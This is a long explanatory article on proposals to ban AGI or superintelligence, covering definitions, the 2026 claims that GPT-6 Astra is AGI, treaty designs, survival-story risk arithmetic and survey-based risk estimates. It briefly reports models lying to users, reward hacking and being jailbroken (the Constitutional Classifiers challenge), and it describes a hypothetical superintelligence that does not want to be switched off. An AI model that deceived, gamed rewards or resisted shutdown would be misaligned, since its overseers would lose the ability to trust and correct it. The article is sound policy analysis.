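# A ban on artificial general intelligence: whether it would reduce existential risk, and what would make it feasible

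## What would a ban on AGI forbid?

A ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a law or treaty against building AI systems that match or exceed people at nearly every kind of mental work. Its supporters, who include AI researchers, campaigners and some legislators, think such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Both dangers are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Supporters mean several different things by "ban", and people in the field define "AGI" in a great many ways.

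### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

AGI usually means AI that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that is substantially better than humans at nearly all of them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is neither.

The common meaning of AGI is imprecise. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires more than parity with people, but only at paid work. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that "human level" leaves open which humans and which abilities. His definition requires a combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks), all at or above the level of the best humans. The blogger natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn't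 build AGI?*, uses a still stricter definition, which many people would call superintelligence: a system that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain, acts on its own for more than a month, runs at least five times faster than a person, copies easily and costs less than human labour.

The fear of AI smarter than humans rests on the belief that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers create a modern AI model by running an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Nobody can set a model's goals by hand either, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis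 and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes a race towards entities that are smarter than humans and pursue their own goals, with no reliable way to keep those goals compatible with ours. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they think that even this would justify a halt.

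### Whether AGI already exists

On some definitions, a ban on AGI would forbid a product already on sale. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler quotes him as calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

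Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived, but he gave no definition (Roytburg, 2026). He had made a similar claim in March, before Astra existed, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AI had already reached that point. Fortune (2026) noted that few researchers accept that test. Sloan goes furthest in *Winter Garden*, dating the arrival of AGI to 2020 and GPT-3, because that one model beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks.

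The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the most quoted test of Astra, did not agree that it was AGI. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up used to compare companies, and 99.9% when software let it carry its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the second set-up, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to conclude from games with fixed rules and closed goals that Astra had this ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, also rejected the claim that Astra was AGI. According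 to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he acknowledged important advances in areas such as programming but saw no evidence of the general ability that conventional definitions require. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* disagrees and accuses the sceptics of raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence.

The case that Astra is AGI looks weak by the standard of OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can carry a workflow through several steps. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

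Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban AGI, defining it more loosely as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A prosecutor could reasonably argue that Astra fits this definition. Whether a ban on AGI outlawed existing products or only future ones would therefore depend on how a single clause was worded. A firm that profits from the label "AGI" today would also have a strong reason to disown it once the label carried a penalty.

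### Why most proposals name superintelligence

Most current proposals avoid part of this trouble by targeting superintelligence instead of AGI. Hardly anyone claims that superintelligence exists, so a government could forbid it without taking a product off the market. Miotti appears to have moved in this direction. His 2023 draft would prohibit both AGI and superintelligence, while *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) warns about systems that outperform humans across all cognitive tasks.

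Scher and colleagues also single out superintelligence because a mistake with it could be impossible to reverse, though they think AGI is dangerous in its own right. They argue that humanity can probably survive most harms from people using AI as a tool, even terrible ones such as new biological weapons, but might not survive a system that no longer needs people.

How quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence seems to matter more to the scope of a ban than which of the two the ban names. An AGI as good as a human AI researcher could work on building its own successor, and Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If they are right, a law that permitted AGI and forbade only superintelligence would leave very little time to act, so their draft agreement would stop progress before anyone built an AGI able to automate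 AI research. On this view, a ban on superintelligence has to forbid at least some AGI in practice. Someone who expects the transition to take decades can draw the line much later and keep more of the benefits of advanced AI in the meantime.

The word "superintelligence" is ambiguous too. The best-known appeal for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference matters little in a petition, but in a statute it could change when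 the ban applies by years, since a system might outperform all humans at most tasks long before it did so at essentially all of them.

### Permanent bans, conditional bans, pauses and pacing

People who want to restrain AI disagree about what to forbid and for how long, and public debate often conflates four proposals.

A permanent ban makes most sense to someone who thinks that control is impossible in principle. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that any safeguard against a superintelligence would work only with some probability, which is not enough if a single failure is final. Many prominent critics of the race to superintelligence stop short of supporting a permanent ban. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could really steer might allow flourishing on a scale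 he thinks is otherwise impossible. Aguirre also leaves open the possibility that humanity will one day choose to build more independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

A conditional ban stays in force until stated conditions hold, however long that takes. Miotti's draft treaty would let an international agency lift the treaty's limits once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such systems safely. The Statement on Superintelligence also calls for a conditional ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the safety condition but omits the requirement for public consent, which would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

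A pause stops some AI development for a set time, or until rules are in place. Unlike the kind of conditional ban the Statement describes, it can end before the alignment problem is solved. The blogger natezsharpe wants the world not to build AGI for now, but thinks a pause on all frontier AI would be premature. Two of his reasons, which draw on the researcher Carl Shulman, are that a pause achieves more when AI is closer to AGI, and that a pause that produced nothing would make the next call for one easier to ignore.

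Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Live Science reports that by autumn 2026, AI company executives were jointly calling for a slowdown. Pacing allows more time for research and new rules, but building superintelligence remains legal, and someone still builds it if it can be built. An executive can therefore call for pacing and oppose a ban without contradiction.

### From the pause letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

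The modern campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi starts his history of such appeals with this letter. Later that year, Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, went further with his draft treaty.

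A year after the letter, an outright ban was still an unfamiliar idea even among people who worried about AI. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2024), asked what governments could do if they had the political support to halt the research completely. He had asked between five and ten people, some of whom knew policy, and none had thought about it. He meant an indefinite moratorium on research "aimed at creating artifacts that are more capable in general than humanity", so export controls on chips and inspections of data centres did not count. He called such artifacts "AGI", though they are closer to what others call superintelligence. He suggested making it a crime to write an AGI, to pay someone to make one, or to conspire to do so.

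Benson-Tilsen anticipated the objection that nobody can define AGI or an attempt to build it. He tentatively replied that courts already decide questions about things they cannot observe, such as whether a killer intended to kill. He also argued that a law people could physically evade would still slow the work, since researchers generally like to publish and to feel that society approves of what they do. That may well be true of most researchers, but the argument is weaker for a secret state project, whose staff would have their government's approval and would not expect to publish.

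Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025 and supplied much of what Benson-Tilsen had found missing. He argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and proposes legal limits on computing power, stricter liability for developers, and an alternative for the industry to pursue, which he calls Tool AI. These systems may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Under this plan, a company could still build a superhuman protein-folding program or a broad assistant that works under close supervision.

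Later in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone built a superintelligence using methods and an understanding of AI even remotely like today's, it would cause human extinction.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the step. The first signatories varied widely in politics and profession. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former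 chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

Some of that breadth probably comes from what the text leaves out. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or how to enforce the ban. The signatories also do not all want the same future. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", while Bengio's comment on signing is about how to advance towards it safely. Both can support a prohibition today, but they might disagree once someone claimed to have met the conditions for lifting it. MIRI's draft agreement, published the following month, and the bills that legislators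 introduced in 2026 were attempts to turn the demand into law.

Whether governments should adopt such a law depends first on whether it would lower the total risk to humanity, counting the dangers that continue without advanced AI, the benefits people would forgo, and the ways a ban could backfire. It also depends on whether the public, companies and rival states could be persuaded to accept a ban, verify that others were keeping it, and enforce it against violators.

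## Why would a ban make catastrophe less likely?

The case for a ban is a short chain of claims, and a critic can break it at any link:

1. Someone may build superintelligence soon.
2. Present methods would not give its makers reliable control over it.
3. A failure of control could be impossible to reverse.
4. With more time, people could solve the control problem, or at least decide more wisely whether to build superintelligence at all.
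5. A ban would buy that time.

The argument matters even if its premises are uncertain, because human survival is at stake. But its conclusion covers only catastrophe caused by AI. A ban would leave the risks of nuclear war and pandemics unchanged.

### How near the danger is, and how bad

MIRI's researchers write in *The Problem* that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research.

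Some critics think technical obstacles will stop AI well short of that. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists their reasons: language models may never learn to plan, however large they get; companies may run out of human writing to train them on; and intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising. The philosophers reply that such obstacles seem more likely to slow AI for decades than to stop it for millennia, and that even millions of human-level AIs, running much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous enough. The objection about planning also looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has done so well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

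Nobody knows when superintelligence could arrive, and Bengio points out that laws and treaties take years or decades to set up, so a government that waited for proof would probably act too late. This is a strong reason to prepare a ban now, but it is a reason to impose one now only for someone who thinks superintelligence might be close.

The evidence on control comes from models that people can still switch off. Scher and colleagues cite results up to 2025 in which leading models lied to their users and "reward hacked", meaning they scored well on a task through a shortcut its designers had not intended. Users could also write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes tests of one of the more serious defences, conducted for the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*.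 People with an incentive to break a protected model spent about 3,000 hours on it. Many obtained some harmful answers, but nobody did so in all ten test cases. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

These results suggest that developers cannot reliably get the behaviour they want, but the results are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want anyone dead. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* objects that MIRI says remarkably little about which goals would lead an AI to exterminate people, and relies instead on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. The critique calls that idea incoherent, since power requires somebody to have power over. The complaint about missing detail seems fair, but the charge of incoherence seems wrong, because an AI could want energy and materials, or want nobody to be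 able to switch it off, without wanting to rule people.

Cappelen and colleagues note that humanity could survive with less alignment than people often assume, since an AI could simply be indifferent to humanity rather than morally perfect. But they doubt that indifference would last, because AI systems and people would compete for resources and control. And if an indifferent AI left for space, AI companies would go back to work on one they could exploit. Bengio makes a related point in response to those who expect AI to be kind, arguing that bargains hold only while neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

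Miotti, writing in Persuasion in June 2026, claims that AI capabilities are drastically outpacing research on understanding and controlling AI. He points to Anthropic's decision in April to hold back its Mythos model because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. That decision shows how far capabilities have come, but it is weak evidence of what such a model would do unprompted. Miotti also attributes a more relevant remark to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

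A critic can accept everything above and still expect engineers to fix AI the way they normally fix things, by learning from failures. Scher and colleagues answer that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. How convincing this is depends a lot on how suddenly capabilities rise, since a gradual rise would give more warnings. But a gradual rise might not be enough to prevent catastrophe. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* presents one person's guess that even if superintelligence arrived smoothly and was somewhat kind, most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later unless someone had built very robust safeguards early on. The guess includes people who give up their bodies more or less willingly, but it still describes a way humanity could lose its future without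 any sudden attack.

### What the time would be for

A ban would only postpone the danger if nobody used the extra time. When it ended, developers would face the same problem with the same knowledge, and possibly with more computing power. One participant in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, says it would be unfortunate to get a pause when nobody had a plan for how to use it.

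The obvious use for the extra time a ban would provide is alignment research. Finke describes two lines of work that might succeed. One tries to list every "feature", or distinct concept, that contributes to a model's output, so that people could explain that output. The other tries to extract the algorithms hidden in a model and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements, though many people in AI consider provable safety intractable.

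The MIRI position contains a tension. If the hardest problems show up only in very capable systems, researchers could not observe them under a ban. They would have to rely on theory and experiments on weaker models, and it isn't obvious that thirty years of this would be enough to solve the problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose making the researchers smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's scientists are like alchemists, who could not tell a real recipe for gold from an exciting mistake. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Unlike an AI, such people would also share the brain structure and emotions of other humans. Yudkowsky and Soares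 have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but the two consider the plan's success very uncertain and want humanity to try several others as well. They also acknowledge that a team of geniuses might try to grab power, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

The plan would take a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many enhanced researchers might need years or decades to work on alignment, so the plan cannot work during a race to build AGI. A participant in the LessWrong thread also hopes for results over decades, through germline engineering, which changes genes that children inherit. Those children would then have to grow up. Anyone who supports a ban for this reason must therefore support a very long one.

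A ban would also give governments and the public time to prepare. Bengio argues that even if someone solved the control problem tomorrow, the world would lack institutions to stop a person, company or state from using superintelligence to oppress everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds the danger of new weapons and the unsettled questions of what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. Building institutions seems a safer bet than alignment research in one respect, since it does not depend on a scientific breakthrough, but governments could still waste ten years.

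Proposals for a ban do not always guarantee funding for alignment research. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, would require member states to pay for the regular budget of the agency that runs the ban, but it leaves alignment research to voluntary contributions. That looks like a mistake if a delay does little good unless people use it to work on alignment.

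How much time a ban would gain depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They therefore want a halt that covers every country. MIRI's governance team also tells critics that a coalition could gain time without every country's signature if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The team thinks a five-year halt might be substantially less risky than racing but might also be too short, and that leaders could end a long halt early. In the July 2026 version of their MIRI paper, Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

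### Other ways to survive

The main rivals to a ban are licensing, a joint international project and the use of early AI systems to do the alignment research.

Under licensing, a developer would need a regulator's approval before building or releasing a powerful system. This would keep far more of the benefits of AI than a ban would, and it could work well for dangers that a regulator knows how to test for. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. A regulator who took this seriously would have to refuse every application to build a superintelligence, so licensing would amount to a ban. Scher and colleagues also doubt that a regulator could wait and step in later, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would need to control its use as well as the training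 of new ones, which would be more invasive than controlling training alone.

A joint international project would address the race. Finke notes that AI companies say they would like to go more slowly and spend more on safety, but fear that others would overtake them. A single project could set its own pace. Its developers would still need to know when going further was safe, so the alignment problem would remain. The project would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and it could become powerful enough to worry the states that created it. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits. If so, the project would need most of the enforcement that a ban needs, and it makes more sense to set one up during a ban than instead of one. Scher and colleagues treat it this way, listing it among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions.

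AI companies have taken up a rival plan, which is to have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI's former Superalignment team worked towards this, and Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment scientists. The plan is attractive because AI could supply so much labour. Bengio points out that a company with one AI as good as a top AI researcher could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. He gives this as a reason to expect a dangerous acceleration, but the same copies could work on safety.

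Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they worry that any AI strong enough to solve the problem may be too dangerous to use. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody could check whether an alignment proposal written by an AI was sound. That objection is serious, but it also applies to human proposals, which nobody can reliably check either. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to reply that enhanced humans would be both better judges and more trustworthy, which is unproven. Scher and colleagues offer arguments but no experiments, and they say that the companies have not published detailed plans. Neither side has enough evidence to justify much confidence.

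A ban would still allow some AI-assisted research. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and in principle they could use them for alignment research. But it would forbid training stronger models for that purpose.

Others would rather rely on defensive technology, as people do with most dangers. Scher and colleagues think such defenses would fail at least once, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to launch and extremely hard to defend against.

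### The ban as a "survival story"

Cappelen and colleagues compare these routes in a single framework. They ask how humanity could still exist in a few thousand years, without having suffered extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They find four main "survival stories":

- technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research, an outcome they call a "cultural plateau";
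- powerful AI arrives but has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity;
- powerful AI with dangerous goals arrives, but people always detect and disable it in time.

Humanity perishes only if all four fail. Let *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* be the chances of success for technical barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight, each estimated on the assumption that the routes listed before it have failed. Then:

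P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

If each of the four routes has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. A person who puts most hope in alignment might choose 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which gives a risk of 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the method and did not derive them from data, but they conclude that a risk below about 5% requires a lot of optimism.

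They take a ban seriously but think it would have to hold for thousands of years, which would be very hard. They also see three obstacles to getting a ban at all. People disagree about whether AI threatens their survival, the rewards tempt governments and companies, and if one developer stops alone, its competitors can still create the risk. A ban might come about through public debate, because AI systems themselves persuaded people to stop, or because accidents frightened people into it.

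Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preventing a medium-sized disaster through safety work might also prevent the ban that would have followed, leaving humanity exposed to a larger disaster later. People who hope an accident will lead to a ban may therefore have some reason to prefer liability, which punishes companies after an accident, to licensing, which tries to prevent one. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, and their examples show why counting on an accident to bring about a ban would be unwise. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments have not systematically banned polluting devices or cars.

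The framework has no place for a temporary ban, and this gap matters a great deal for most actual proposals. If governments banned superintelligence for 30 years and then built it, the ban would count as a failure, and its benefit would appear only as a better chance of alignment or oversight. For the person whose estimates gave a risk of 21.6%, raising the chance of a lasting ban from 20% to 50% would cut the risk to 13.5%. A temporary ban that raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 80% would instead cut it to about 8.6%. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how a ban could be worthwhile without lasting forever. If the 30 years left the chances of alignment and oversight unchanged, however, the ban would be worthless, because the risk would still be 21.6%.

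### How a ban would end

Finke reviewed the ending provisions of eight earlier agreements or families of agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None stated conditions under which its goal would count as achieved and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave, so negotiators of an AI ban would have little to copy when writing conditions for ending the ban.

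Finke then graded seven ways to relax limits on AI training. The criteria were how well a condition for relaxing the limits tracks the real danger (accuracy), how clearly everyone could tell it had been met (verifiability), how much freedom states would keep (sovereignty), and the record of similar clauses in past treaties (precedent).

| Way to relax the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
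|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body proposes | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

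Some of these grades are debatable. A grade of "medium" for accuracy seems generous for an absence of incidents, since Finke accepts that a quiet period under a ban may be weak evidence of what would happen without one. Someone who opposes relaxing the ban could also stage an incident.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

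This design requires less of governments at the start, so it should be easier to sign. Its weakness is that the limits lapse if governments deadlock, however dangerous AI still is. A company that expected a deadlock could spend the five years preparing for the limits to end. The proposal is therefore a pause by default, and it becomes a conditional ban only if the parties later choose to make it one.

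The MIRI draft, by contrast, would last until the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a track record of several years' success, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse existed, and a monitored global project was ready to proceed carefully. They leave the details open. The treaty draft by Yudkowsky and Soares also creates a council of 15 states that could change the limits on computing power by majority vote, after trying for 24 hours to reach consensus. The council could tighten the limits quickly if needed, but a majority of impatient governments might loosen them.

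### Whether anyone could measure a scientific consensus

Both the MIRI draft and the Statement on Superintelligence make expert agreement a condition for going ahead. Expert opinion is fairly easy to measure. For example, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. It is harder to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how much agreement is enough.

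Finke considers asking a council of experts to compare the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might not accept the answer, because they could be more or less cautious than the council or more concerned about unemployment. A narrower approach would list technical problems in advance, like the prize problems in mathematics, and relax the ban when someone solved them. That would be much easier to check, but experts would first have to agree that solving those problems was enough. The Statement sets an even harder test by requiring agreement that development *will* be safe. Scientists would have to judge whether a safe method existed and also predict how a particular builder would behave.

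The choice of experts could decide the result. Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that would profit from ending the ban. A long ban, however, might drive these people out of the field and leave mostly supporters of the ban. Finke proposes starting now with a survey of experts in the United States and China, and expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, though perhaps some unexpected agreement.

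A workable rule would probably set the question, the panels and the required majority before the ban began, and would require separate American and Chinese panels to reach the same result several years in a row. Even then, the experts could agree and be wrong, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares raise with their comparison to alchemists. A consensus would deserve more trust if it rested on methods that had repeatedly predicted how new systems behaved, so the track record Scher and colleagues ask for seems more useful than the vote.

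### The case for never lifting it

Cappelen and colleagues make an argument that supports a permanent ban, although they do not call for one. They think developers would keep making even a safe superintelligence more powerful, and each new ability would bring some chance of disaster. Over thousands of years, these small risks would add up. On this view, ending a ban under any condition would bring the danger back, however sensible the condition looked when governments agreed to it.

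The same arithmetic counts against a permanent ban. A ban with just a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no monitoring regime can last forever and that humanity will need "some other off-ramp".

International law would not make a ban permanent either. Finke explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent, even if its text doesn't provide for this. Under a "permanent" ban, then, no country would have the right to leave by choice, and lifting the ban would require the agreement of every government bound by it.

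## How large is the yearly risk with and without a ban?

A ban on AGI would postpone the *transition risk*, the one-off risk people take when someone first creates AGI or superintelligence. Meanwhile, people would still face the *background risk*, the continuing yearly risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and pandemics. This background risk would add up with every year of the ban. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls these two kinds of risk "step risks" and "state risks", terms it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

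The risk with a ban and the risk without one can each be expressed as an *annual risk*, or hazard rate, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In the calculations below, "AGI" means a system capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe if it went wrong. A chatbot does not count just because its maker calls it AGI.

### From two estimates to a yearly figure

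The annual risk from AGI is the chance that it arrives in a given year multiplied by the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe. If those chances are 10% and 20%, the annual risk is 2%.

On these estimates, the total risk can never exceed 20%, however many years pass, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Compounding the 2% yearly risk over fifty years would overstate the total, at about 64%. After ten years there would be a 65% chance that AGI had arrived and a 13% chance that it had caused a catastrophe. The yearly figure is useful for judging how urgent the danger is, but how much a ban could reduce the risk depends on the total.

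### When AGI might arrive

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey on this question, polling AI researchers in December 2024 and publishing the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. If the chance of reaching that point is the same every year, it is just under 4% a year.

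When asked about jobs instead, the same researchers gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, which works out at about 0.9% a year. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart, and the survey paper does not fully explain the gap. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must make several judgement calls to fit a curve to each person's pairs and combine the curves.

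Opinion has also changed quickly. In 2022, the forecast date for machines doing every task was 2059, but in under three years it moved 17 years earlier. The answers in AI Impacts' latest results were already 21 months old when they were published.

More recent evidence points to earlier dates, but it is weaker. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that about 70% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. These figures are shares of a small group,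 not probabilities, so they cannot be used directly in the multiplication.

An expert panel described in *Introducing LEAP* gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 23%. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Spread over five years, 23% is about 5% a year, though a commenter on the announcement argued that the announcement had misreported what the panel was asked.

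The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will fully automate coding and when superintelligence will follow. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened its timelines. The group's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), has the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own research. Taken literally, the title implies a chance of arrival in 2027 above 50%. An assumption of 10% a year has no better justification than that it lies between the surveys and the most aggressive forecasts.

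### How likely AGI is to end in catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% straight to 10%.

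Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That study put the same question to 241 language models, and their combined estimate was also 10%. The models' estimate adds almost no evidence, because they probably learned from text that discusses the surveys.

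The risk if someone builds AGI without a ban should be higher than the 10% survey figure, because the survey question doesn't ask respondents to assume that anyone keeps building. A researcher who expects governments to step in, or AGI never to arrive, will give a lower answer for that reason. For example, a researcher who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and puts the overall risk at 10% must think that AGI, if it arrives, has a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe. People often misquote the figure. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it", which adds the assumption of continued building. His description also leaves out disempowerment that people survive, which the question covers, but this difference matters less for a ban.

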